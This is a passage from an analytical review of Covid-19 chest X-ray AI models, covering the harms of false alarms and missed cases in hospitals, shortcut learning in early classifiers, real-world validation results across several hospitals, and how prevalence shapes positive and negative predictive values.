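### Uninfected patients in the wrong bed

The best count of what happens to patients after a false alarm also comes from Basel, though it covers viral tests rather than X-rays. *Diagnostic Value and Outcomes of Systematic SARS-CoV-2 Screening in Asymptomatic Patients* (Weiss, Urwyler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75,667 saliva tests that the hospital ran on 42,666 patients without symptoms in 2021 and 2022. Of the 761 patients who tested positive, 278 (36.5%) had a false alarm by the hospital's definition. Half of the 278 went into isolation, and 46 of them shared a ward or room with infected patients.

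Seventy of the 278 received drugs for Covid-19. All 70 received dexamethasone, which dampens the immune system, and 67 also received the antiviral remdesivir. Their doctors had thought the symptoms fitted Covid-19 but later attributed them to other conditions. Nine patients had a procedure canceled or postponed, and six of these procedures were elective operations. One patient with lymphoma received a chemotherapy cycle without one of its two drugs.

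Some of the 278 were probably infected. The hospital's definition included people with a weak positive result and no second test within 72 hours, and a weak result can occur early or late in a real infection. Isolation and steroids may have been more justified for these patients. However, Weiss and colleagues may have undercounted delays, because they relied on medical records, which do not mention every delay.

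A false alarm from an X-ray model would probably harm each patient more than the Basel errors did. The Basel patients had no symptoms when the hospital tested them, and their false results were largely due to chance in the laboratory. An X-ray model raises false alarms mainly on images that look abnormal, from patients with heart failure, bacterial pneumonia or another lung disease that needs its own treatment. A patient with bacterial pneumonia who waits two days on a Covid ward needs antibiotics during that time, and doctors who believe the Covid label may not give them.

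Few studies have measured such delays directly. *The Impact of False Positive COVID-19 Result* (Alsheikh, Ibrahim and AlFaraj, 2021) describes one patient, a 54-year-old woman whose false positive put her on a Covid ward and delayed the search for her actual illness. *False-positive Xpert® Xpress SARS-CoV-2 assay in an emergency room and trauma center* reports that 3,546 rapid tests produced 20 positive results, 12 of them wrong. Five of those 12 patients needed surgery, and three had it late because of the result. Both papers show that a false positive can delay care, but neither estimates how often this would happen after an X-ray.

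False alarms also use up rooms. In Basel in 2020, Ragozzino and colleagues counted 1,218 patients who came in with suspected Covid-19, of whom 67 were infected, so the hospital had to take precautions for 17 uninfected people for each infected one. It had too few single rooms for that, so staff kept suspected cases in shared rooms behind dividers or floor markings, gave them masks and a toilet of their own, and moved them only after a positive result. This made false alarms much less of a burden. The risk to roommates looks small, but 27 people are too few to measure it.

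When hospitals and care homes tested their own workers, a false alarm could leave them short of a worker. Surkova, Nikolayevskyy and Drobniewski (2020), in *False-positive COVID-19 results*, warned of disruption to a British health service with 1.1 million employees, and wanted an immediate second test for any health worker with a positive result. They cited estimates that between 0.8% and 4.0% of swabs from uninfected people came back positive. The upper estimate cannot be right for summer 2020, because by their own figures only 1.7% of all swabs from patients and health workers, and 0.5% in the wider community, were positive. Care-home managers in Liverpool, interviewed for *Implementing lateral flow devices in long-term care facilities*, also feared losing staff to wrong results from rapid tests, and one put the chance of a false positive at 50/50.

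### How strong is the case that misses are worse?

Surkova and colleagues explain that testing policy had put misses first because undetected cases had done terrible damage in hospitals and care homes, and people with mild or no symptoms were spreading the epidemic. *SARS-CoV-2 antigen testing* adds that isolating an uninfected person harms that person, their household and their workplace, but that this has to be weighed against the harm of missing people who are infected. Another reason to put misses first is that a miss can start a chain of infections, whereas a false alarm usually harms one person. A positive call also prompts staff to check it, while a negative call gives them a reason to stop looking.

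The Basel studies allow a rough comparison of misses and false alarms on one harm, the infection of other patients. About one roommate was infected for every three misses. Of the 278 false alarms, 46 led to contact with infected patients. If 16% to 26% of those 46 caught the virus, as roommates did in Basel and Ontario, there would have been seven to 12 infections, or one for every 23 to 38 false alarms. By this measure, a miss was about ten times as harmful as a false alarm. The two studies cover different years and different tests, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and setting a threshold from it would also require weighing the other harms.

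How much more harmful a miss is than a false alarm depends heavily on where the uninfected patients wait. Before the London trust changed its rules, Wake and colleagues found 30 patients with little or no sign of Covid-19 on four Covid wards, along with 38 confirmed or strongly suspected cases. All 30 shared a ward with confirmed cases, and 13 were in open bays. After the change, 12 of 55 such patients still shared a ward with confirmed cases. If every false alarm sends an uninfected patient to such a ward and 16% of these patients catch the virus, there is one infection for every six false alarms, and a miss is only about twice as harmful as a false alarm. *The impact of false positive COVID-19 results* (2020) argues that false alarms make up a larger share of positive results when the virus is rare, but each one may do more harm when it is common.

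The argument also weakens when the isolation beds are full. Suppose the invented hospital has 140 isolation places. At the higher threshold the model flags 140 patients, of whom 100 are infected, and all of them get a place. At the lower threshold it flags 400, of whom 160 are infected. If staff fill the places in order of arrival, about 56 infected patients get one and 104 wait elsewhere, so the hospital isolates fewer infected patients even though the model misses fewer. Staff could avoid this by giving the places to the patients with the highest scores, but they would then isolate the same 140 people as at the higher threshold, so lowering it would gain them nothing.

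Swab shortages also limit how far a hospital can lower the threshold in pathway B, since it restricts swabs to flagged patients because it does not have enough of them. A lower threshold would otherwise make sense there, because a miss goes uncorrected while a false alarm leads only to one swab and a short wait. In the invented hospital, lowering the threshold raises the number of swabs from 140 to 400 a day and finds 54 more cases, about one for every five extra swabs. That is worthwhile if swabs are plentiful but impossible if the hospital has only 140 a day. If it has 1,000 a day, it does not need the model to choose whom to swab.

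In pathway C nothing corrects either error, and both last longer. The main reason to tolerate false alarms is that a second test will soon correct them, which does not happen here. An uninfected patient may spend the whole stay among infected patients, taking a steroid, while the real illness goes untreated. Missed patients also keep infecting others, so a miss may still be the worse error on a ward with open bays. But a developer cannot assume that without knowing what illnesses the uninfected patients have and what will happen to them.

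The assumption that a miss does more harm than a false alarm holds best where infection spreads unnoticed among frail people, isolation rooms are available, and a reliable second result arrives within hours. If every patient has an RT-PCR result within 90 minutes, neither the missed patient nor the falsely flagged one waits long in the wrong place, so it hardly matters which error the model's threshold favours.

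### The balance after 2021

The virus was no harder to catch in a shared room in 2022 than in 2020. The Ontario study covers 2022, when the Omicron variant was dominant, and its figure of 26.3% is higher than those from Basel and Cleveland in 2020, although the studies followed up roommates in different ways. But by 2022 most patients in rich countries had been vaccinated or infected before, and the virus killed a much smaller share of those who caught it. A miss therefore did less harm, while canceled operations, occupied rooms and late antibiotics did about as much harm as before.

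Patients with cancer or a transplant gained less from this. Ponsford and colleagues point out that vaccines work poorly in several of these groups and that vaccinated staff can still spread the virus. A miss therefore remained dangerous for these patients. Doctors also had a new reason to find infections quickly, because antiviral pills such as nirmatrelvir with ritonavir work best in the first days of symptoms. A hospital could reasonably keep strongly favouring positive calls on a transplant ward after it had stopped doing so elsewhere.

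The results of screening also depended on how widespread the virus was. In Basel's 60 weeks of high incidence, 55,408 tests found 460 patients with a true infection and raised 249 false alarms. In the 29 weeks of low incidence, 20,259 tests found 23 true infections and raised 29 false alarms. Finding one infected patient took about 120 tests when incidence was high and 880 when it was low. Weiss and colleagues concluded that screening everyone may help when the virus is widespread but has limited benefit, and possible harms, when it is not. The hospital in Belgrade stopped screening patients on admission in April 2024 because there were so few cases left to find.

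## How accurate were the models on real patients?

The number of missed cases and false alarms at any threshold depends on how well a radiologist or model can tell infected patients from uninfected ones on an X-ray. Developers hoped their models would match or replace radiologists, so radiologists' results are the natural comparison.

### What radiologists achieve

Cochrane pooled 17 studies in which people read the chest X-rays of 8,529 patients with suspected Covid-19, of whom 5,303 were infected. The readers called 73.1% of the infected patients positive and 73.3% of the uninfected patients negative. At those rates, a hospital with 200 infected and 800 uninfected patients would have 54 missed cases and 214 false alarms.

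The individual studies behind these averages varied widely, with sensitivity from 44% to 94% and specificity from 24% to 93%. The reviewers could not explain this variation by how each study defined a positive X-ray or by the test it used to establish who was infected. Across all 98 studies in the review, including those of CT and ultrasound, they judged the risk of bias high or unclear in 53% for how patients were chosen and in 65% for the reference test. They left out studies that had excluded patients with normal images, a precaution that some model developers did not take.

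Part of the spread probably comes from differences between readers. *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography in high COVID-19 prevalence setting* covers 680 patients who came to the emergency department of a European hospital in February and March 2020. An experienced radiologist had a sensitivity of 79.0% and a specificity of 81.2%. Two residents, reading the same X-rays together, had a similar sensitivity (75.1%) but a specificity of only 57.9%. Among the 133 uninfected patients, the radiologist raised about 25 false alarms and the residents about 56.

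Cochrane estimated that CT detects 56% of infections in people without symptoms, but this estimate is based on only seven studies and has a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 74%. Chest X-rays would probably detect fewer, since they are usually less sensitive than CT.

Most tests of models report an AUC, while tests of people usually report one pair of sensitivity and specificity. Such a pair can be converted to a rough AUC if the readers' impressions of infected and uninfected patients follow bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, Cochrane's pooled figures correspond to an AUC of about 0.81, the experienced radiologist's to 0.88 and the residents' to 0.73.

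### Near-perfect scores and shortcuts

In its first test, COVID-Net did far better than the specialists, with a sensitivity of 91.0% and only one false alarm. A network that outperforms them by this much has either found signs they cannot see or learned to recognize something other than the disease.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated whether the models had learned to recognize the disease. Covid-19 X-rays were scarce, so developers took them from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave and colleagues did the same, taking 408 Covid-19 images from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 images of uninfected patients from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two collections, such as lettering or cropping, matched infection status perfectly.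 Janizek told the Allen School, the University of Washington computer science school where the three worked, that a network can then learn to recognize the collections without learning anything about the disease. Researchers call such misleading clues shortcuts.

DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset that they expected to be safer. All of its X-rays came from the Valencia region of Spain, but the 96,270 X-rays of uninfected patients were from one hospital, while the 1,596 Covid-19 X-rays were from several hospitals and a later period. The researchers trained networks on each dataset, then tested them on unused images from the same dataset and on images from the other one.

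The networks did very well on their own dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on the other. This presumably means half of the margin above an AUC of 0.5, which would take a near-perfect model to about 0.75, since halving the AUC itself would leave the model no better than chance. Performance also dropped sharply for the networks trained on the Spanish images, so taking all the images from one region had not solved the problem.

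DeGrave and colleagues tested several other possible explanations for the drop. Simpler networks, which might have been less prone to memorizing odd details, did no better on outside images. The Covid-19 images from scientific papers may have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, but the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19.

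To see what the networks were using, the researchers then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to the score. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the small letter that marks the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image, or the diaphragm. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to redraw X-rays of uninfected patients to look like those in the Covid-19 collection, and vice versa. It made the lungs paler or darker, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed side markers and changed the borders of the image.

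Finally, they edited the images by hand. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the side markers of an infected and an uninfected patient. This raised the network's estimate of the uninfected patient's odds of Covid-19 by a factor of about a million and lowered its estimate of the infected patient's odds by a factor of about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size 1,000 times almost never had as large an effect. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to be in the Covid-19 collection, raised the estimated odds about 700-fold.

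A test at another hospital does not always expose a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and which side the X-ray beam had entered from, in images from both new and familiar hospitals. If more men than women are infected in both places, a network that has learned to recognize men will look fairly accurate in both. The researchers therefore concluded that less than half of their networks' performance came from real signs of Covid-19, even though half of it survived on outside data. The argument is sound, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts, so the share that came from real signs is a guess.

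*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check a collection of images for shortcuts before training a model on it. The researchers built networks that each respond to one kind of shortcut, then tested whether each network could separate the infected from the uninfected images. If it could, the collection contained that shortcut. They found differences in sharpness and contrast between the two groups in COVIDx, the public collection behind COVID-Net, but none in three collections that medical professionals had put together. The method can find only the kinds of shortcut that researchers think to test for.

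Shortcuts can also arise within one hospital group. *Diagnosis of Coronavirus Disease 2019 Pneumonia by Using Chest Radiography* took its non-Covid pneumonia X-rays from October to December 2019 and its Covid-19 X-rays from February to May 2020. Any change in the hospitals over those months, such as in the use of portable machines, could have helped the network tell the two groups of patients apart. Zhang and colleagues, from the same group, corrected this in their 2022 model by using X-rays of both kinds of patient from the same months.

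### The Minnesota hospitals

Sun and colleagues tested a model under the conditions developers had intended for such models. They knew about shortcuts, so their software isolated the lungs in each image before classifying it. It also set aside about 10% of the images as too unusual and left them for a person to review. Because the training data included few infected patients, they trained the network to reduce its average penalty on whichever group, infected or uninfected, it was handling worse.

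On 10 November 2020 the model was connected to the patient records of 12 hospitals in Minnesota. It scored the X-rays of adults in the emergency departments and wards who had tested negative or whose infection status was unknown. It did not run on patients who had tested positive, since they already had a diagnosis.

The AUC fell as the test came closer to real use:

| Test of the Minnesota model | AUC |
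|---|---|
| Public image collections | above 0.95 |
| Its own hospitals, July 2020 | 0.80 |
| Indiana University | 0.76 |
| Emory University, Atlanta | 0.72 |
| Real-time use, first week, 683 X-rays | 0.70 |
| Real-time use, January to March 2021, 5,335 X-rays | 0.70 |

These figures come from the 2021 preprint. *AI falls short diagnosing COVID-19 in real-world trial* (Morton, 2022) gives 0.72 for Indiana and 0.66 for Emory, based on the version a journal published in 2022. Even the Indiana figure may be too high, because the uninfected patients there were X-rayed in 2019 and the infected ones in 2020.

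The AUC was low because the scores of infected and uninfected patients overlapped. Half of the infected patients scored 0.1 or less, and a quarter of the uninfected patients scored 0.1 or more. The model did better with severe disease, but even patients who later needed intensive care had a median score of only 0.2. Sun and colleagues observed that patients with high scores usually had Covid-19, while patients with mild disease scored much like uninfected ones. For patients with low scores, they suggested a second model trained only to separate mild Covid-19 from other conditions. That model would have little information to use if mild cases leave little trace on the X-ray.

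Two features of the study may have made the model look somewhat worse than it was. Sun and colleagues counted a patient as infected if a positive RT-PCR result came within four weeks of the X-ray, so some may have caught the virus after the X-ray. They also left out patients with a known infection, which they suggest may have removed the more obvious cases. But the remaining patients are the ones for whom a hospital would want a model.

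The preprint also lists a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.45 for January to March 2021. The 0.97 looks like an NPV rather than a PPV, and the recall may be the specificity. Precision rose from 0.95 to 0.98 as the prevalence fell from 7.1% to 3.5%. An NPV normally rises as a disease becomes rarer, while a PPV falls. The 0.97 is also just above the 95% NPV that a program would reach by calling everyone negative. If it were a PPV, a sensitivity of 45% would mean only about four false alarms among 5,077 uninfected patients. A model with so few false alarms at that sensitivity should have an AUC of at least 0.72, unless it ranked the remaining patients worse than chance.

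The journal version adds a comparison with two radiologists, who each read 1,638 X-rays. According to Morton, the radiologists were right on 67.8% and 68.6% of the images, and the model on 63.5%. Accuracy does not show whether the model's extra errors were misses or false alarms. In a University of Minnesota Medical School statement that Murphy quotes in *Experts concede that 'overly optimistic' AI imaging studies do not translate*, Christopher Tignanelli, one of the senior researchers, called for standards that require testing such models on outside patients or in real time before journals publish them.

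### Tests in other hospitals

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test on old records, using 26,633 X-rays from 15,097 patients, of whom 3,277 were infected. One group of patients came from the Detroit hospitals that had supplied the training images, but from a later month. The other three came from hospitals in Wisconsin, 11 hospitals around Valencia, and a collection from several American institutions. The AUC was between 0.79 and 0.82 in all four groups, and at the same threshold of 0.7 the model found about half of the infected patients in each.

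These results are more consistent than Minnesota's, probably because the training images had fewer shortcuts, but also because the evaluation left out most infected patients with clear lungs, who are the hardest to find. Zhang and colleagues used a program to remove X-rays without abnormal findings. Judging by the program's own test, at the threshold they used it would have removed about two-thirds of the normal X-rays and a tenth of the abnormal ones.

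Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a larger training set helps. With images from 100 patients, the AUC was between 0.70 and 0.73 on the four test sets. With 2,000 patients it was 0.77 to 0.81, and with 6,000 it rose by only another 0.01 to 0.02. They fitted a curve to the results from the smaller sets, and it predicted the result for 6,000 patients almost exactly. If the curve continues to hold, even a much larger training set would not raise the AUC far above 0.82. The limit seems to be how much an X-ray shows about the infection.

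One model did better. Drozdov, Szubert and colleagues (2021), in *Development and prospective validation of COVID-19 chest X-ray screening model*, trained a model called CovIx on X-rays from the Glasgow area from March to May 2020. They tested it on 3,289 X-rays taken there between June and September from emergency patients with symptoms, 249 of them from infected patients. The AUC was 0.86. At the threshold they used, the sensitivity was 55% and the PPV 40%, which implies a specificity of about 93%. (The sensitivity of up to 83% in the abstract is for patients aged 49 to 60, the group in which the model did best.) The hospitals belonged to the same health board as those that supplied the training images, so the study tested the model on later patients but not on new hospitals.

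Drozdov and colleagues found that of 105 infected patients whom CovIx missed, only 23 had typical signs of Covid-19 on the X-ray. Of 226 false alarms, 196 were on images with other abnormalities, such as fluid around both lungs together with a dense patch in one. The model's errors were mostly on X-rays that a radiologist would also have found difficult. When they ran CovIx on 5,000 X-rays taken before the pandemic, it flagged 156 (3%) as positive, compared with about 7% of uninfected patients in the summer of 2020, all of whom had symptoms.

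Drozdov's team ran two other models on the same 3,289 X-rays. COVID-Net classified 98% of them as positive. Its sensitivity was therefore 99%, but its PPV was 7%, about the share of infected patients in the group, and its AUC was 0.54. Judged by missed cases alone, it would have been the best of the three models. DeepCOVID-XR, which had reached an AUC of 0.90 in its developers' own test, fell to 0.65 and detected only 7% of the infected patients. Most of its training images were taken from the front, as hospitals do for patients too ill to stand, but only 28% of the Glasgow images were. Several members of Drozdov's team worked for the company that developed CovIx, and the team converted the images to a simpler format for the two rival models, which may have put those models at a disadvantage.

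COVID-Net failed mainly because of its training images, not its design. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published designs, including COVID-Net, afresh on 20,515 X-rays from the NCCID. They then tested the models on 11,204 X-rays from hospitals in Leeds, which had supplied none of the training images. The AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, and the COVID-Net design reached 0.72. The best model found 65% of infected patients. Its precision and accuracy imply a specificity of about 77%, so it raised roughly two false alarms for every infected patient it found.

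On 852 X-rays from a hospital in Granada, Spain, the AUCs were 0.59 to 0.71. This set was harder in one respect, because 76 of its 426 infected patients had normal X-rays and another 100 had only mild changes. Harkness and colleagues also repeated the Leeds test without patients who had another kind of pneumonia, using a smaller group for whom the hospital had recorded this, and the best model's AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88. Much of the difficulty is therefore in telling Covid-19 from other pneumonias, and an emergency department cannot exclude patients who have them.

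The models also worked less well for women. In Leeds, all ten missed a larger share of infected women than of infected men. Drozdov and colleagues found the same pattern in Glasgow, as did Sun and colleagues in Minnesota. Drozdov and colleagues suggest this is because men tended to have more severe disease, which shows more clearly, and because breast tissue can look like a haze over the outer lungs. A threshold that gives an acceptable sensitivity overall may therefore miss too many infected women.

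In the most recent of these tests, *A comparison of CXR-CAD software to radiologists in identifying COVID-19*, Linsen, Kamoun and colleagues (2025) ran two commercial products on the X-rays of 671 patients in Malawi and Zambia, 540 of whom were infected. One product had an AUC of 0.57 and the other 0.70. The researchers had hoped to test more products, but many companies had withdrawn their Covid-19 software, and the two that took part did so on condition of anonymity.

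The better product reached an AUC of 0.75 in Malawi and 0.66 in Zambia. The Malawian figure is less reliable than it looks, because 53 of the 57 uninfected patients there came from one hospital, which had only 11 of the 212 infected ones. Differences between that hospital's images and the others' could have helped the software tell the two groups apart, as differences between image collections helped the early models. The better product's AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.65 after the Omicron variant took over, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the drop may be due to chance.

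| Test | Images or patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, 2021 | 5,335 X-rays | 0.70 |
| Detroit, Wisconsin, Valencia and a multi-site US collection | 15,097 patients | 0.79–0.82 |
| Glasgow, CovIx | 3,289 X-rays | 0.86 |
| Glasgow, two models from elsewhere | 3,289 X-rays | 0.54 and 0.65 |
| Leeds, ten models | 11,204 X-rays | 0.65–0.78 |
| Granada, the same ten models | 852 X-rays | 0.59–0.71 |
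| Malawi and Zambia, two products | 671 patients | 0.57 and 0.70 |

### Models and radiologists on the same X-rays

*Artificial intelligence for imaging-based COVID-19 detection* (Kriza, Amenta and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 studies that compared models with human readers, five on X-rays and seven on CT. The models did as well as the readers or better, and their results varied less, but Kriza and colleagues also found risks of bias and weak statistics in the studies. One of the X-ray studies was the original test of DeepCOVID-XR. That model did as well as a panel of five radiologists on images from the hospital group that had trained it, but then failed in Glasgow, a larger loss of accuracy than a radiologist would have after moving to another hospital.

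*COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence* (Baruah, Runge and colleagues, 2022) compared a commercial product with three radiologists on 120 X-rays, half of them from infected patients. The product had a sensitivity of 65.1%, a specificity of 65.0% and an AUC of 0.68, compared with 60.9%, 60.0% and 0.67 for the radiologists. Baruah and colleagues concluded that the product was not inferior, but with so few images the confidence intervals for the AUCs run from below 0.6 to above 0.75, so either the product or the radiologists could be clearly better in practice.

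Drozdov and colleagues found a bigger advantage for their model. On the first 100 X-rays of their test period, CovIx had a sensitivity of 82% and a PPV of 82%, while the joint reading of four radiologists had 41% and 64%. Only 17 of those patients were infected, so CovIx found 14 and the radiologists seven. Over the full 3,289 X-rays, CovIx's sensitivity was 55% and its PPV 40%, so it probably did better on the first 100 by chance. The radiologists were fairly junior, with six months to four years of experience after their final examination.

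In Malawi and Zambia, radiologists had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 49%. They did about as well as the better AI product and clearly better than the other. Their specificity was 74% in Malawi and 30% in Zambia. A different radiologist read the images in each country, so the difference in specificity may be due to the readers as much as the patients.

Together with the Minnesota result, these comparisons suggest that a good model reads X-rays for Covid-19 about as well as a radiologist. That could be useful in a hospital without one. It also means that the models did not find a hidden signal in the images that would have made them much more accurate than human readers.

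### How much room this leaves for a positive lean

Most AUCs lie between about 0.7 and 0.82, excluding models that failed outright and tests in which shortcuts probably inflated the result. The table shows how much specificity a hospital would keep at each level of sensitivity if it wants to miss few infected patients, assuming scores follow bell curves of equal width. The last column is for an AUC of 0.95, roughly what the Minnesota model appeared to achieve on public images.

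| Sensitivity wanted | AUC 0.70 | AUC 0.82 | AUC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 46% | 67% | 93% |
| 90% | 29% | 51% | 85% |
| 95% | 18% | 36% | 75% |

Among 800 uninfected patients, a model set to 90% sensitivity would raise about 120 false alarms at an AUC of 0.95, 400 at 0.82 and 560 at 0.70. Developers who argued in 2020 for strongly favoring positive results were looking at results like those in the last column, where doing so adds few false alarms.

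Real models probably raise even more false alarms to catch the last few infected patients than the table suggests. In Zhang and colleagues' Detroit test, the model had an AUC of 0.82 and a specificity of 94%. Bell curves with the same AUC and specificity would give a sensitivity of 40%, but the model reached 51%. Because it did better than the bell curves at this high threshold and the AUC is the same, it must have done worse at lower thresholds. This could happen if some infected patients had obvious signs and others had almost none.

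Suppose that 60% of infected patients have signs that a model always recognizes, and that the other 40% look just like uninfected patients. The AUC is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, close to the best results above. To find 90% of infected patients, the model has to flag three-quarters of those without signs, and because it cannot distinguish them from uninfected patients, it also flags three-quarters of the uninfected. The specificity is 25%, compared with 46% if the scores followed bell curves with the same AUC.

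In a hospital with 200 infected and 800 uninfected patients, this model would find 120 of the infected patients with no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to find 60 more would add 600 false alarms, or ten for each additional patient found. Flagging three-quarters of the remaining patients at random would work just as well, on average.

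## How many of the positive calls are right?

The examples so far have assumed a hospital where 200 of every 1,000 patients are infected. When the virus is rarer, a model finds fewer infected patients but raises at least as many false alarms, so a smaller share of its positive calls are right. A doctor therefore can't tell from sensitivity and specificity alone how likely a positive call is to be right.

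### Calculating PPV and NPV

The number of right positive calls is the number of infected patients times the sensitivity. The number of false alarms is the number of uninfected patients times 1 minus the specificity. The PPV is the right positive calls divided by all positive calls. With *P* for prevalence, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity:

PPV = (*Se* × *P*) / (*Se* × *P* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *P*))

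The NPV is the right negative calls divided by all negative calls:

NPV = (*Sp* × (1 − *P*)) / (*Sp* × (1 − *P*) + (1 − *Se*) × *P*)

Both formulas follow from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. They appear in *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* (Ying, Maguire and colleagues, 2020), a statistical guide for eye tests.

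Researchers need the formulas because they can seldom measure PPV and NPV directly. According to *The Sky Has Its Limits in COVID-19 Testing*, that would mean following up people after a negative result, which is often impossible or unethical. Most studies instead include people with and without the disease in a proportion the researchers choose. The paper gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at a prevalence of 1%. Among 10,000 people, the test finds 90 of the 100 infected people and raises 990 false alarms, so its PPV is 8.3%.

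Dividing the correct positive calls by the false alarms gives a shorter rule. The odds of infection after a positive call are the odds before it times *Se* / (1 − *Sp*). For the human readers in Cochrane's review, with a sensitivity of 73.1% and a specificity of 73.3%, that factor is about 2.7. A doctor can apply the rule to a single patient by replacing the prevalence with a personal estimate of the probability that the patient is infected. If the estimate is 50%, a positive reading raises it to 73%. If it is 2%, as it might be for a patient who came in with a broken wrist, a positive reading raises it to only 5%.

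### The same readers at three prevalences

The table applies Cochrane's pooled figures to 1,000 patients at three prevalences. One is 62%, the share of patients who were infected in the pooled studies. The other two come from the hospitals where Sun and colleagues ran their model. Infected patients accounted for 139 of 683 X-rays there in the first week and 258 of 5,335 between January and March 2021.

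| Per 1,000 patients | 62% (pooled studies) | 20.4% (Minnesota, first week) | 4.8% (Minnesota, early 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, positive call | 453 | 149 | 35 |
| Uninfected, positive call (false alarms) | 101 | 213 | 254 |
| Infected, negative call (misses) | 167 | 55 | 13 |
| Uninfected, negative call | 279 | 583 | 698 |
| PPV | 82% | 41% | 12% |
| NPV | 63% | 91% | 98% |

When 62% of patients are infected, about four of every five positive calls are right, but more than a third of patients with a negative call are also infected, so staff could not safely send them to an open ward without a swab. At 20.4% prevalence, most positive calls are wrong, and about one in 12 patients with a negative call is infected. At 4.8%, seven of every eight positive calls are wrong, as are about one in 55 negative calls.

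Suppose staff act on the X-ray reading before any swab result arrives, and put flagged patients in bays of four and everyone else in separate bays of four. If staff assign patients at random within each group, a flagged patient who is uninfected shares with at least one infected patient 99% of the time at the highest prevalence (20.4%), 80% at the middle one (4.8%) and 32% at the lowest. Across all bays, sorting by X-ray alone reduces the number of uninfected patients who share with an infected one from about 395 to 307 in every 1,000 patients at 20.4%, and from 131 to 119 at 4.8%.

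These PPVs are approximate. Cochrane's 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 61.9% to 82.2%, and at 4.8% prevalence that range alone means the PPV could be anywhere from 9% to 17%. Hospitals also don't know the prevalence precisely, a problem that *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* examines. Prevalence keeps changing too. In Minnesota it fell from 7.1% to 3.5% between early January and mid-March 2021, enough to cut the human readers' PPV from 17% to 9%.

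A model's PPV depends on the prevalence of Covid-19 among the patients whose X-rays it reads. The Minnesota model, for example, skipped patients who had already tested positive. The faster a hospital's swab results come back, the fewer infected patients remain for the model to find, and the lower its PPV.

Greater sensitivity does little to raise a low PPV. If readers caught every infected patient at 4.8% prevalence and raised the same number of false alarms, their PPV would rise only from 12% to 16%. For half of their positive calls to be right without finding any more infected patients, they would need a specificity of about 96%. Lowering the threshold reduces specificity, so it usually lowers a PPV that is already low.

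### Test sets with too many infected patients

Developers usually reported PPVs from their own test sets, which held a far larger share of infected patients than most hospitals do. Wang and colleagues tested COVID-Net on 300 images, 100 each of healthy lungs, other infections and Covid-19. Covid-19 images made up a third of the test set but only 2.6% of the whole collection. *Identification of images of COVID-19 from Chest X-rays using Deep Learning* (2020), which compares programs on the same collection, gives the same split of test images. COVID-Net made 92 positive calls and 91 were right, a PPV of 98.9%.

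Balancing a test set is a sensible way to measure sensitivity when Covid-19 images are scarce, but reading the PPV directly off the same set is a mistake. Ying and colleagues warn against this for studies with equal numbers of people with and without a disease. They advise researchers to calculate the PPV from the study's sensitivity and specificity and the prevalence where doctors will use the test.

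The next table does this for COVID-Net and its successor, COVID-Net CXR-2, using the counts behind their published results. Pavlova and colleagues compared the two networks on the second test.

| Network and test | Sensitivity | False alarms | PPV in the test | PPV at 4.8% | PPV at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-Net, first test | 91.0% | 1 of 200 | 98.9% | 90% | 65% |
| COVID-Net, second test | 93.5% | 0 of 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
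| COVID-Net CXR-2 | 95.5% | 6 of 200 | 97.0% | 62% | 24% |

The two networks look nearly equal on the second test, but at a prevalence of 1%, three out of four positive calls by the newer network would be wrong. *COVIDx CXR-3* (2022), which describes a later, larger version of the image collection, still lists the 97.0% and the 100% as benchmarks for other developers. In that collection, 53.3% of the images come from infected patients, but only 17.5% of the patients are infected, because each infected patient contributed more than five images on average. A PPV calculated per image gives a patient with five X-rays five times the weight of a patient with one.

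The PPVs of 90% and 65% for COVID-Net's first test are based on a single false alarm. Ying and colleagues recommend an exact confidence interval when errors are this few. Here it runs from about one false alarm in 8,000 uninfected patients to one in 36, so at a prevalence of 1% the PPV could be anything from 25% to 99%. COVID-Net raised no false alarms in its second test, but its PPV at that prevalence could still be 34%, because a network that raises false alarms in 1.8% of uninfected patients would sometimes raise none in 200.

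PPV also depends on what other illnesses the patients without Covid-19 have. COVID-Net's one false alarm was among the 100 patients with another infection. If every patient without Covid-19 in a hospital had another infection and the network was wrong about 1% of them, its PPV at 4.8% prevalence would be 82%. All of these calculations assume that the network does as well in a hospital as on its developers' images. In Glasgow it did worse, calling almost everyone positive.

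Wang and colleagues' design target, a PPV of at least 80%, has the same weakness. In a test set like theirs, a network with 80% sensitivity could meet that target while raising false alarms in 10% of uninfected patients. At 4.8% prevalence, the same network would have a PPV of 29% and raise more than two false alarms for each infected patient it found.

### A sensitivity reported as a PPV

Karim and colleagues reported a PPV of 96.12% for DeepCOVIDExplainer's Covid-19 calls, but that figure is the model's sensitivity. Their test set had 129 Covid-19 images, of which the model called three pneumonia and two normal, so it found 124 of 129, or 96.12%. Calculating the PPV would also require the number of false alarms.

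They had swapped the definitions of PPV and recall (sensitivity). They wrote that the PPV shows how many of all infected people would get a positive result, and they explained their recall of 90.5% by noting that some patients who test positive do not have the disease. They then compared the 96.12% with COVID-Net's PPV of 98.9% and judged it acceptable, but the 96.12% is a sensitivity and should have been compared with COVID-Net's sensitivity of 91.0%.

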